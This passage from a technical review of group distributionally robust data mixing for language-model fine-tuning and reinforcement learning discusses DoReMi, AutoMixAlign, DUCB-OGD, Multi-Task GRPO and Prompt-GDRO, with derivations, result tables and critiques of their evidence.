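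The choice of reference model therefore affects which sources receive weight. A reference trained on a mixture may have a high loss on a source that is rare in that mixture. The excess loss on that source is then small, even though the model being trained could still improve on it considerably. Corrado and colleagues avoid this in AutoMixAlign by training a separate reference, or specialist, on each task's data. If the models are the same size, training k specialists takes no more updates than training one reference on all the data for the same number of epochs, and the specialists can be trained in parallel.

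Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, show how much depends on what is subtracted. They give each group a constant r_g, called a calibration term, and consider

min over θ of max over g of (L_g(θ) − r_g)

A model that minimises the average loss over any mixture of groups also solves this worst-group problem if r_g is that model's own loss on group g. A better solution would need a lower loss on every group and would therefore have a lower average loss too. For non-convex losses, the result holds for local minima.

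The choice of reference model can determine the mixture. In the example with L_A = θ² and L_B = 4(1 − θ)², equal weights give θ = 0.8, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. If these losses are used as the calibration terms, both excess losses are zero at θ = 0.8 and any change in θ makes one of them positive, so minimising the worst excess loss gives θ = 0.8 again. Specialist models would reach zero loss on their own groups, so subtracting their losses leaves the original solution, θ = 2/3.

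If DoReMi's reference model had fully minimised the loss on the default mixture, it would already solve the proxy's problem, with the default proportions as a possible equilibrium q. But the main model of 280 million parameters, the same size as the reference, had a lower loss on every source after the same number of steps, so the reference was still far from its minimum. DoReMi seems to have found a mixture from which a model learns faster, rather than a better compromise between sources at the end of training. Its adversary also counts only positive excess losses, which the theorem does not cover.

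Calibration cannot make a hard group easier to learn. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training on each group separately to check whether the best achievable results are acceptable. If a group's results are not, it needs more data or a better model. Without these, group DRO may sacrifice performance on the other groups for a small gain on the hardest one.

### When one mixture can replace the adversary

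DoReMi's last step assumes that a fixed mixture can do the work of a changing q. Słowik and Bottou prove part of what this requires. If θ* is a local minimum of the largest group loss, and the losses are differentiable, there are non-negative weights λ_g that sum to 1 and satisfy

Σ λ_g ∇L_g(θ*) = 0

If no such weights existed, some direction would lower every group's loss, and θ* could not be a minimum. The result also holds with calibration terms, because subtracting a constant from a loss does not change its gradient.

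With convex losses, λ is therefore the fixed weighting that Sagawa and colleagues also proved to exist. With other losses, θ* can be a maximum of the mixture's loss instead of a minimum. In Słowik and Bottou's counterexample, the two groups have the losses

L_1 = tanh(1 + θ) + εθ² and L_2 = tanh(1 − θ) + εθ²

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and ε is tiny. The larger loss is lowest at θ = 0, where both are about 0.76. The average of the two has zero slope there, but it falls to about 0.12 at θ = 2, while the larger loss rises to almost 1. Training on equal shares therefore moves away from the worst-group solution, and any other mixture has a nonzero slope at θ = 0.

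An adaptive q does not always solve this problem either. A calculation for small steps near θ = 0 shows that the usual multiplicative update makes θ and q spiral away from the solution. If q instead responds immediately to the current losses, with the Kullback–Leibler penalty used by ALSO, θ = 0 is stable when the penalty strength λ is below about 0.28. Słowik and Bottou also warn that standard algorithms can miss solutions of this kind.

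They expect the problem to be uncommon in large networks, but say that a firm conclusion needs more evidence. If every group's loss curves upwards at θ*, so does the loss of every mixture, and θ* is then a minimum of the loss of the right mixture. Measurements of trained networks suggest that the loss is flat in most directions and curves upwards in a few.

A suitable mixture, when one exists, depends on the model, the loss and the calibration terms. No theorem implies that a mixture suited to a model with 280 million parameters also suits one with 8 billion. The average of the group weights over a training run can also differ from their final values. In the example with L_B = 4(1 − θ)², the right weight on A is 2/3. If q weights the groups equally for half the run and correctly for the other half, the average weight on A is 0.58. A new model trained on that mixture ends at θ = 0.74, with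 losses of 0.55 on A and 0.27 on B, instead of 0.44 on both.

### AutoMixAlign's version of the problem

AutoMixAlign changes q while the main model trains. Corrado and colleagues designed it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair, y₊, is preferred to the other, y₋. The loss compares the model π_θ with a frozen copy π_0 of the starting model:

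−log σ(β × [log(π_θ(y₊)/π_0(y₊)) − log(π_θ(y₋)/π_0(y₋))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant. The loss starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69. It falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and reaches 0.31 when β times the bracket equals 1. The formula printed in the AutoMixAlign paper leaves out the logarithms inside the bracket.

Before the main run, each specialist trains with DPO on one task for three epochs. The main model, or generalist, then minimises the clipped excess loss, max(ℓ − ℓ_spec, 0), where ℓ_spec is the specialist's loss on the same example. The adversary also uses this quantity, whereas in DoReMi clipping affects only the adversary. Once the generalist matches the specialist on an example, that example no longer contributes to the gradient.

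Clipping the learner's loss seems to prevent some overfitting. Without it, the generalist's loss on coding data fell below the specialist's within half an epoch. The unclipped generalist scored 48.6% on the programming test MBPP, below the starting model's 49.9%. With clipping, the resampling version scored 55.8% and the reweighting version 54.3%.

The resampling version, AMA-S, differs from the reweighting version, AMA-R, in how it samples, but it also divides the adversary's loss estimates by q_g. With large batches this division may soften AMA-S's objective, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of sampling.

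### Three combinations of tasks

Corrado and colleagues tested both versions on Zephyr 7B, a model of 7 billion parameters, in three setups:

- **Setup 1:** helpfulness (Chatbot Arena 2024) and coding (CodeUltraFeedback).
- **Setup 2:** helpfulness (UltraFeedback) and harmlessness (SafeRLHF).
- **Setup 3:** helpfulness (Chatbot Arena 2024), coding (CodeUltraFeedback) and harmlessness (SafeRLHF).

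IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. MBPP and HumanEval test programming, and Toxigen measures how often answers are non-toxic. The two baselines use ordinary DPO, sampling either from the pooled data or equally from each task. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

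| Setup and test | Starting model | Pooled data | Equal draws | AMA-R | AMA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: IFEval | 35.30 | 39.74 | 42.51 | 42.51 | 43.44 |
| 1: AlpacaEval | 8.64 | 15.23 | 11.20 | 18.15 | 15.61 |
| 1: MBPP | 49.90 | 37.77 | 36.33 | 51.44 | 51.08 |
| 1: HumanEval | 50.46 | 47.82 | 51.83 | 54.88 | 50.61 |
| **1: average** | 36.08 | 35.14 | 35.47 | 41.75 | 40.19 |
| 2: IFEval | 35.30 | 41.22 | 44.18 | 44.55 | 44.55 |
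| 2: AlpacaEval | 8.64 | 6.90 | 15.51 | 16.21 | 16.88 |
| 2: Toxigen | 51.60 | 99.99 | 99.93 | 99.74 | 99.99 |
| **2: average** | 31.85 | 49.37 | 53.21 | 53.50 | 53.81 |
| 3: IFEval | 35.30 | 38.63 | 47.50 | 48.43 | 43.62 |
| 3: AlpacaEval | 8.64 | 11.32 | 11.78 | 17.77 | 13.04 |
| 3: MBPP | 49.90 | 50.00 | 27.70 | 54.32 | 55.76 |
| 3: HumanEval | 50.46 | 54.88 | 37.80 | 55.49 | 53.66 |
| 3: Toxigen | 51.60 | 99.91 | 99.99 | 95.91 | 99.80 |
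| **3: average** | 39.18 | 50.95 | 44.96 | 54.38 | 53.18 |

Both versions had higher averages than the baselines in every setup, though only slightly higher than equal draws in setup 2. They also outscored a model made by averaging the specialists' parameters with equal weights, which scored 39.43, 50.51 and 51.50. In setup 1, however, a merged model with three quarters of its weight on the helpfulness specialist scored 40.43, slightly more than AMA-S.

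Reweighting did at least as well as resampling in these tests. AMA-R had the higher average in setups 1 and 3, and AMA-S in setup 2. Of the 12 individual comparisons, AMA-R did better in six and AMA-S in five, with one tie. The two versions used the same specialists, batch size and number of epochs, so they needed nearly the same amount of computation. The DPO baselines used about half as much because they need no specialists.

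Corrado and colleagues evaluated one model per method in each setup, so the differences could be noise. AMA-R's lead on HumanEval is seven of 164 problems in setup 1 and three in setup 3. Its 4.8-point lead on IFEval's 541 prompts in setup 3 is about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent and ignore variation between training runs.

An ablation in the same paper gives a rough idea of the total noise. In setup 3, Corrado and colleagues fixed q at equal weights in both AMA-R and AMA-S. This makes reweighting and resampling almost the same procedure, so their results should differ only by noise. The scores differed by 3.0 points on IFEval, 4.2 on AlpacaEval, 2.5 on MBPP and 1.8 on HumanEval. Most of the gaps between the adaptive versions are about this large. One pair of runs is a crude measure of noise, but it is enough to show that AMA-R and AMA-S can't be ranked with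 confidence.

### Freezing the average weights

Another ablation tests the last step of DoReMi without changing model size. Corrado and colleagues averaged the task weights over an adaptive run, then trained a new model with the weights fixed at those averages. The table shows the average scores in setup 3.

| Task weights | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 54.38 | 53.18 |
| Fixed and equal | 52.61 | 52.05 |
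| Fixed at the adaptive run's average | 54.09 | 50.70 |

With resampling, which DoReMi uses for its large model, the average weights did worse than equal weights. The score on MBPP fell to 45.3%, below the starting model's. With reweighting, the average weights kept nearly all of the benefit. This is limited evidence against assuming that average weights from one run will work in another, even when the model and data are the same. It provides little evidence about transfer from small models to large ones in pretraining, where there are more sources and the loss is different.

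According to the paper, both versions took their fixed weights from a run of AMA-S. If so, the bottom row is the paper's cleanest comparison of reweighting and resampling, because both use the same target q and neither uses an adversary. Reweighting leads by 3.4 points, mainly because its MBPP score was 8.6 points higher. Theory does not explain such a large advantage, since resampling should have less gradient noise, so the result needs to be repeated with more runs.

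### A test with eleven tasks

Corrado and colleagues also built a mixture of eleven tasks to show where reweighting with equal draws is inefficient. One task had 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, and each of the other ten was a copy of the same 250 coding examples. Both AMA versions trained for one epoch of 12,500 draws, or about 49 updates with batches of 256.

AMA-R drew equally from every task, so it trained on only about 1,136 harmlessness examples and used each coding example about 45 times. AMA-S soon raised its probability of drawing harmlessness data. The share of non-toxic answers quickly approached 100% with AMA-S but reached at most 90% with AMA-R.

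The number of draws was equal, so the test supports the argument about wasted computation. But the disadvantage comes from drawing equally from each task, not from using loss weights. SafeRLHF supplies 80% of this dataset, so reweighting with s = p would have drawn about 10,000 harmlessness examples. The duplicated tasks also make equal draws unusually wasteful. The main setups have two or three distinct tasks, so AMA-R takes half or a third of its draws from each, which may be why it does not fall behind there.

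### A second comparison on preference data

Zang and colleagues compared AMA-R and AMA-S with their own sampler, DUCB-OGD, which tracks recent losses and also samples sources it has not drawn from lately. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models with DPO on HelpSteer3, a human-preference dataset, with three sources: code, multilingual and science questions. Each run used 16,000 examples. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer higher, and the minimum is the accuracy on the worst source.

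| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, minimum | Qwen2.5-3B, average | Llama3.2-3B, minimum | Llama3.2-3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draws | 76.76 | 80.53 | 73.79 | 81.06 |
| AMA-R | 78.19 | 79.45 | 74.22 | 78.00 |
| AMA-S | 80.25 | 82.35 | 77.37 | 80.48 |
| EXP3 sampler, excess loss | 77.78 | 79.98 | 71.37 | 79.94 |
| Fixed weights | 75.00 | 80.57 | 80.24 | 81.75 |
| DUCB-OGD | 79.33 | 81.59 | 77.42 | 81.88 |

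Resampling does better here. AMA-S's minimum is 2.1 points higher than AMA-R's on Qwen and 3.2 higher on Llama, and its average is higher on both. The length of training may help explain the difference from AutoMixAlign's own results. Zang and colleagues avoided repeating examples, so equal draws limited how much AMA-R could learn from the hardest source. In three epochs, a model has more chances to learn from that source. Their measure is also closer to the training objective than benchmarks such as AlpacaEval.

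Like AMA-S, the EXP3 sampler resamples according to excess loss, but its minimum is 2.5 points lower on Qwen and 6.0 points lower on Llama. It is also below AMA-R on both models. The EXP3 sampler estimates the specialists' losses from the first 100 steps of a run with equal draws, instead of training specialists. Changing the adversary and the reference therefore affected the results at least as much as switching from reweighting to resampling did.

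Zang and colleagues set fixed weights separately for each model from the same loss estimates. These weights had the best minimum on Llama and the worst on Qwen, which supports the doubt about relying on one recipe for fixed mixtures. Zang and colleagues report that DUCB-OGD was best in five of six main settings, but that count excludes the fixed weights, which beat DUCB-OGD by 2.8 points on Llama.

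### Repeated runs and time per step

Zang and colleagues compare equal draws with DUCB-OGD on Qwen2.5-3B, using three random seeds. The minimum accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) was 76.76 ± 1.65 with equal draws and 79.33 ± 0.62 with DUCB-OGD. DUCB-OGD was ahead with all three seeds, by 2.57 ± 1.04 points on average. This is better evidence than the single-run comparisons, although three seeds are still few.

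They give no such spread for the accuracy of AMA-R or AMA-S. If single runs of these methods varied as much as runs with equal draws, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which is larger than the 2.1-point gap on Qwen. The gap has the same direction on both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

The methods took almost the same time per step on the same type of processor, an Nvidia A100.

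| Method | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Equal draws | 21.90 ± 1.29 |
| AMA-R | 21.47 ± 1.24 |
| AMA-S | 21.72 ± 1.36 |
| DUCB-OGD | 21.94 ± 1.14 |

This is expected because all four methods process batches of the same size. Resampling saves time only if it needs fewer steps. The times for AMA-R and AMA-S exclude the training of their specialists. DUCB-OGD needs no specialists because it uses the ordinary loss, but it can therefore give too much weight to sources whose loss cannot fall further.

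### Supervised fine-tuning

Zang and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on 32,000 example answers from a mathematics source and a general-instruction source. They evaluated the models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and on IFEval. They report the lower of the two scores and the average.

| Model | Equal draws, lower score | DUCB-OGD, lower score | Equal draws, higher score | DUCB-OGD, higher score |
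|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.85 | 24.02 | 36.73 | 29.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15 | 28.52 | 51.57 | 47.26 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 22.07 | 24.22 | 29.89 | 26.36 |

DUCB-OGD raised the lower score by 1.2 to 2.2 points, but the higher score fell by 3.5 to 6.9. Someone who cares only about the weaker ability would accept this exchange, but the loss is large compared with the gain. The gains are also uncertain. All the scores are consistent with tests of 512 questions. If the tests were that size, the three gains amount to 6, 7 and 11 questions, and each lower score has a standard error of about 2 points.

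The other adaptive methods in this experiment were samplers based on EXP3. EXP3 with the ordinary loss as its signal came within 1 point of DUCB-OGD's lower score on all three models. A version that favoured sources whose loss was falling had a higher average than DUCB-OGD on each model. These results compare ways of choosing s, and none of the methods used loss weights.

The sampler's signal may also be a poor guide to benchmark scores. On Llama3.1-8B, average token-prediction accuracy was 73.7% with equal draws and 73.6% with DUCB-OGD, and the lower of the two sources' accuracies rose only from 70.3% to 71.2%, but benchmark scores changed by several points. An adversary that balances training losses may therefore not balance the abilities that developers want to measure.

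## Reinforcement learning on generated answers

Preference optimisation trains on existing answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores. Filling a batch therefore takes much more computation, and many of the prompts in it have no effect on the model. As a result, the mixture of groups in the sampled prompts can differ widely from the mixture the model learns from.

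### Several answers to each prompt

In the simplest setting, a program checks each answer, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to learn from such rewards. As *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains, GRPO does away with the extra network that an older method, PPO, uses to estimate values. Instead, the model writes G answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage

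A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ

where r_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It also clips the ratio between each answer's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it, which limits how far one batch can move the model.

The "group" in GRPO is this set of answers to one prompt. It is unrelated to the groups of data in group DRO, which here are tasks, data sources or levels of difficulty.

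If one of four answers is correct, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no gradient, except from any penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the model solves a prompt with probability a, all G answers are correct or all are wrong with probability a^G + (1 − a)^G.

| Chance of a correct answer | No gradient with 4 answers | With 8 answers | With 72 answers |
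|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 48% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | almost 0% |

The figures for 90% and 99% are the same as those for 10% and 1%, so very easy prompts are as likely to be useless as very hard ones.

The compute used for each drawn prompt goes mainly to writing its answers, which happens before anyone can tell whether the prompt will give a gradient. With 72 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each, a single prompt can take about 295,000 tokens. Skipping the backward pass for low-weight groups can save compute in ordinary training, but it helps less here because the model has already written the answers.

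### Drawn and effective proportions

Suppose training draws two tasks equally, and 20% of the first task's prompts and 80% of the second's give no gradient. Out of 100 prompts from each task, 80 from the first and 20 from the second affect the model. In general, if group g makes up a share s_g of the draws and a share f_g of its prompts give no gradient, its share of the prompts that affect the model is proportional to s_g(1 − f_g). Even if an adversary raised the second task to 80% of the draws, the two tasks would contribute only equal numbers of these prompts.

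DAPO, a widely used extension of GRPO, uses "dynamic sampling", which *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes as updating the model only on prompts whose rewards vary. DAPO discards the other prompts and fills the batch with useful replacements, but if these follow the same s, the split stays at 80 to 20.

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026; presented at ICML) proposes a sampler that corrects the split. It resamples prompts so that the useful ones, rather than all those drawn, follow q. For a batch of b prompts, it works as follows.

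1. Draw the target number of useful prompts for each task, n_g, at random from q, so that the targets add up to b.
2. Compute m_g = 1/(1 − f_g) for each task, with a maximum of 5, using a running estimate of f_g.
3. Set s_g proportional to q_g m_g.
4. Draw 3b prompts from s and have the model write a set of answers to each.
5. Discard the prompts that give no gradient.
6. If some tasks are still below their targets, draw another 3b prompts from those tasks, with probabilities proportional to each task's shortfall times m_g. Filter them in the same way, and repeat until every target is met or a limit on the number of rounds is reached.
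7. Keep up to n_g useful prompts from each task, and fill any remaining places at random from the surplus.

The model then takes an ordinary GRPO step on the batch, without loss weights. In the two-task example with q = (0.5, 0.5), the factors m_g are 1.25 and 5, so s = (0.2, 0.8). With b = 32, the first round draws about 19 prompts from the first task and 77 from the second. About 15 from each are useful, just short of the average target of 16, so a second round is often needed. Without the factors, the first round would yield about 38 useful prompts from the first task and only 10 from the second.

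Whether an 80 to 20 split needs correcting depends on what q is meant to control. A short calculation, which Ramesh and colleagues do not make, shows why. Let h_g be the average gradient over all of group g's prompts, including the zeros. Drawing from q gives the average step Σ q_g h_g, as group DRO requires. The average over useful prompts alone is h_g/(1 − f_g). DAPO's filter combines these larger gradients in shares proportional to q_g(1 − f_g), so the factors cancel and the step keeps its direction. The ratio-preserving sampler instead gives

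Σ q_g h_g/(1 − f_g)

In the example, this weights the second task's average gradient four times as heavily as the first's, even though q is the same for both. The sampler therefore changes the target as well as the batch. This may still be useful, because it keeps a task from stalling when few of its prompts give a gradient. An adversary could also produce much of this effect by raising q on that task.

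### Why the adversary follows rewards

Group DRO normally raises q on groups with high loss, but the GRPO loss is a poor measure of how well the model is doing. Ramesh and colleagues point out that it can be zero both when every answer to a task is wrong and when every answer is right. The advantages for a prompt always sum to zero, so the standard GRPO loss on freshly generated answers is also zero for any mix of right and wrong answers, again apart from any penalty. The gradient is still useful because it depends on which answers have positive advantages.

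Their adversary therefore uses each task's average reward, J_g. They begin with the problem of maximising the average reward while keeping the rewards of every pair of tasks within ε of each other. In the resulting game, the adversary can move weight away from equal shares with a penalty of ε per unit, so it gains by doing so only if two tasks' rewards differ by more than ε. With ε = 0, this is group DRO with low reward in place of high loss. In their tests, that version concentrated on whichever task was currently worst and almost ignored Countdown, one of the three tasks.

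The final algorithm does not use ε. It scores each task by

I_g + λJ_g

where I_g is the improvement in the task's GRPO objective over the last step, and raises q on tasks whose score is below the q-weighted average. The improvement still comes from the GRPO objective, but a change in that objective is more informative than its level. On the same set of answers, it shows whether the update made the better answers more likely.

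The constant λ sets the balance between helping the task with the lowest reward and helping tasks that have stopped improving, and the method approaches the worst-group objective only when λ is large. Suppose two tasks have rewards of 0.3 and 0.5, and only the first is improving, by 0.06 per step. With λ = 0.2 the scores are 0.12 and 0.10, so weight moves to the second task even though its reward is higher. With λ = 1 the scores are 0.36 and 0.50, so weight moves to the first.

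### Worst-task results and ablations

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B for 720 steps on Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). The model generated 72 answers to each prompt. The table gives accuracy on the task where it was lowest.

| Method | Worst-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, equal draws | 30.3% |
| GRPO with adaptive q only | 41.9% |
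| DAPO, equal draws | 52.6% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler with equal q | 54.6% |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.25 | 58.8% |

Most of the 28.5-point gain over GRPO comes from DAPO's filtering and looser clipping, which together add 22.3 points. Preserving the task ratios adds 2.0 points and the adversary's adaptive q adds another 4.2, though the split could differ if the parts were added in another order. Adaptive q without the sampler lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%, whereas the sampler with equal q reached 68.9%, above DAPO's 65.2%.

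In the run with adaptive q alone, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts. Based on these averages, an ARC prompt was roughly a fifth as likely to give a gradient as a prompt from the other two tasks.

Another ablation kept the filtering and redrawing but stopped enforcing the ratios. The adversary raised ARC's weight from 0.43 to 0.63 in response, which only partly compensated: ARC's share of the batch was 0.36 instead of 0.43, and its accuracy was 62.4% instead of 64.8%. With 200 test puzzles per task, a single score has a standard error of up to 3.4 points, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence, but the effect on the batch is much clearer.

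With nine tasks (easy, medium and hard versions of the same three), the method reached a worst-task accuracy of 46.3% at λ = 1.2, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Training on the three families one after another reached 41.1% at best, and the model lost accuracy on earlier families. Raising λ improved worst-task accuracy but lowered average accuracy. The experiment also kept prompts whose answers differed only in formatting. Ramesh and colleagues give a wrong but correctly formatted answer a reward of 0.1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of (0.1, 0, 0, 0) produce the same advantages as (1, 0, 0, 0). The model may therefore have learned only how to format its answers from some of the prompts kept on hard tasks.

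A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions. Its worst-task accuracy was 37.6% with Multi-Task GRPO at λ = 0.2, 25.0% with DAPO and 15.0% with GRPO.

### What the extra answers cost

Ramesh and colleagues also timed the three-task experiment on two H200 processors. GRPO completed its 720 steps in 80 hours, or 400 seconds per step.

| Method | Seconds per step | Average accuracy at 80 hours | Worst-task accuracy at 80 hours | Hours to reach 50% on the worst task |
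|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 400 | 53.7% | 34.5% | not reached |
| DAPO | 659 | 59.4% | 43.2% | 98.0 |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 727 | 60.6% | 53.6% | 38.6 |

Preserving the ratios made each step about 10% slower than DAPO's. Multi-Task GRPO took 327 seconds longer per step than GRPO, while DAPO took 259 seconds longer than GRPO. Most of the extra time therefore comes with DAPO's oversampling and filtering rather than with the task ratios.

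The number of generation rounds rose to between 2 and 2.25 as more prompts became useless, while DAPO always used one. A 10% increase in time is small by comparison. The extra rounds may have occurred mainly late in training, or generating more answers at once may have used the processors more efficiently. The times don't separate generation from the model update, so we can't tell from them whether either explanation is right.

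Multi-Task GRPO's steps are slower, but it still leads at equal training time. Smaller differences than this need more caution, because GRPO's worst-task accuracy is 34.5% in the timing comparison and 30.3% in the ablation, apparently with the same training setup.

### Tracking the worst source without filtering

DUCB-OGD, the sampler that follows recent losses and returns to neglected sources, also works with GRPO if it treats low reward as high loss. Zang and colleagues tested it on the three puzzle tasks with 10,000 training samples and on CommonsenseQA with 6,400. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday reasoning questions, which they divided into social, physical, causal-temporal and general. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst source.

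| Data and model | Equal draws | EXP3, reward | EXP3, reward and improvement | DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.73 | 16.01 | 16.30 | 16.53 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89 | 21.70 | 20.91 | 21.81 |
| Puzzles, Llama3.2-1B | 10.79 | 11.13 | 11.01 | 15.40 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 65.38 | 67.44 | 61.54 | 69.77 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama3.2-3B | 69.23 | 72.09 | 69.23 | 74.41 |
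| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 81.40 | 77.22 | 79.75 | 81.40 |
| CommonsenseQA, GLM4-9B | 77.91 | 79.07 | 82.56 | 84.88 |

DUCB-OGD was best in six of the seven rows and tied with equal draws in the other. Its average accuracy was at most 0.24 points below that of equal draws. The consistency across models is encouraging, but the individual gaps are uncertain. The CommonsenseQA scores are consistent with only 78 to 86 test questions per source, which would give each score a standard error of 4 to 5 points. On GLM4-9B, DUCB-OGD's lead over equal draws would then be six questions. On the two Qwen puzzle models, DUCB-OGD and reward-based EXP3 score almost the same.

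The EXP3 version with reward and improvement imitates how Multi-Task GRPO sets its weights, but it leaves out the filtering and the ratio-preserving sampler. Its results are weak evidence about Multi-Task GRPO as a whole, because most of that method's gain over GRPO came from those missing parts. All the samplers in this comparison control only which prompts training draws, so the mixture of useful prompts can still differ from the mixture drawn.

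Zang and colleagues also tested DUMP, which samples more often from sources with larger absolute advantages. Its worst-source accuracy was lower than DUCB-OGD's in every row. With binary rewards and many answers per prompt, the average absolute advantage is 2√(a(1 − a)), where a is the success rate. This is largest at a success rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so DUMP favours prompts of medium difficulty and can undersample a source the model almost always gets wrong.

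### Prompt-GDRO scales the advantages

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, from January 2026, uses reweighting with s = p in its Prompt-GDRO method, although it calls the method's adversary a sampler. The method groups prompts into ten bins by how often at least one of eight answers has recently been correct, so a prompt changes bins as the model gets better or worse at it. Grouping prompts this way makes the method usable on data without task or difficulty labels.

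At each step, Prompt-GDRO updates each bin's smoothed score S_b, giving the bin's latest average GRPO loss a weight of 0.12. Each bin then gets the multiplier

ω_b = exp(η_q S_b)

with η_q = 0.65 and a maximum of 15. The method also limits S_b to a fixed range. Every advantage in the bin is multiplied by ω_b. The multiplier passes through GRPO's clipping unchanged, because that clipping acts on the probability ratio and not on the advantage.

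The paper gives two reasons for scaling instead of redrawing. Scaling leaves the number of generated answers unchanged, and the paper considers it equivalent, on average, to training with the adversary's weights. The paper also argues that the multipliers need not sum to 1, since a common factor only changes the step size.

That equivalence holds only if the bins are equally large. The following derivation is not in the paper. If a share p_b of the prompts is in bin b, the average step is

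Σ p_b ω_b ∇L_b

so the bin's share of the total weight is proportional to p_b ω_b, not to ω_b. With p = (0.8, 0.2) and multipliers of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, and the hard bin receives one third of the total. The adversary's normalised weights are one third and two thirds, so the hard bin should have received two thirds. The correct multipliers are q_b/p_b, here 0.42 and 3.33.

For fixed losses, the uncorrected method's weights are proportional to p_b exp(η_q L_b). These weights still maximise the worst-case objective with ALSO's Kullback–Leibler penalty, with p as the reference distribution and λ = 1/η_q. The paper's analysis instead uses the uniform distribution as the reference, which would treat large and small bins alike. A penalty around p is reasonable if a tiny bin shouldn't dominate training, but it limits how much the method can help rare groups. For example, a bin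 with 1% of the prompts and the maximum multiplier of 15 receives only 13% of the weight if all other multipliers are 1.

The penalty is also strong, so a difference of 1 between two bins' losses changes the ratio of their multipliers by a factor of only 1.9. The paper proves that its smoothed objective exceeds the largest loss by at most log(10)/η_q, but at these settings the bound is 3.5, which is large compared with rewards between −1 and 1.

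### The frequency correction

The experimental settings include the optional correction that divides a bin's average loss by its share of the batch. The correction doesn't remove p_b from the average step, because the division happens inside the exponential. For example, suppose two bins with p = (0.8, 0.2) have the same loss, so each should get half the weight.

| Loss in both bins | Multiplier for the large bin | Multiplier for the small bin | Small bin's share of the weight |
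|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 5.08 | 46% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 15 | 62% |

The small bin's share depends on the level of the loss, even though the bins are equally hard in every row. A negative loss, which GRPO can produce, makes the correction reduce the small bin's share. Dividing the final multiplier ω_b by p_b would give the intended weights at any loss level. Drawing prompts from q would also give the intended weights, without large multipliers.

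The limit on advantages could also weaken the multipliers. The experiments keep advantages between −5 and 5, but with four answers per prompt, an advantage can't exceed 1.73 in size before the multiplier is applied. The limit can therefore take effect only if the code applies it after the multiplier, in which case it would reduce the largest advantages once the multiplier exceeds about 2.9.

### What Prompt-GDRO's results show

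Ramesh and colleagues' objection also applies to Prompt-GDRO's signal, since the method as printed uses the GRPO loss to measure difficulty. The loss seems to measure something other than difficulty, because late in training the learned weights were highest in bins where the model found a correct answer to most of the prompts. An adversary that followed error rates would favour the bin with the fewest solved prompts.

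The paper describes the weights as leading the data towards a "learnable frontier", because the average bin under the weights was at first higher than the average bin in the data. Equal multipliers would produce the same pattern. Most prompts start in the low bins, so an equally weighted average of the bins starts above the data's average, and the difference disappears as the model improves.

The main experiments compared Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO, a second method from the same paper, with ordinary GRPO. They used three Qwen3 base models, trained on about 14,000 mathematics prompts with an average of four answers per prompt. For each run's best checkpoint, the table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

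| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

Prompt-GDRO gained 4.9 to 7.4 points, and its average accuracy was higher than GRPO's on all six benchmarks at all three sizes. This is good evidence that changing the weights helped, but little evidence about the worst groups, because these are overall scores. The bins' success rates don't provide that evidence either. The lowest bin is defined as the prompts the model almost never solves, so its success rate stays low however many prompts leave it.

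A smaller study on the MATH dataset did measure worst-group accuracy, counting one answer per problem. It was 33.92% with GRPO, 37.7% with a group DRO baseline based on classes, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The simpler baseline therefore achieved about two thirds of Prompt-GDRO's gain over GRPO. The baseline concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread it over about 24, so the study can't have used the ten bins of the main experiments. The paper presents the study as a toy validation. Neither this study nor the main experiments compare scaling the advantages with drawing the same prompts more often.

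### Changing the number of answers

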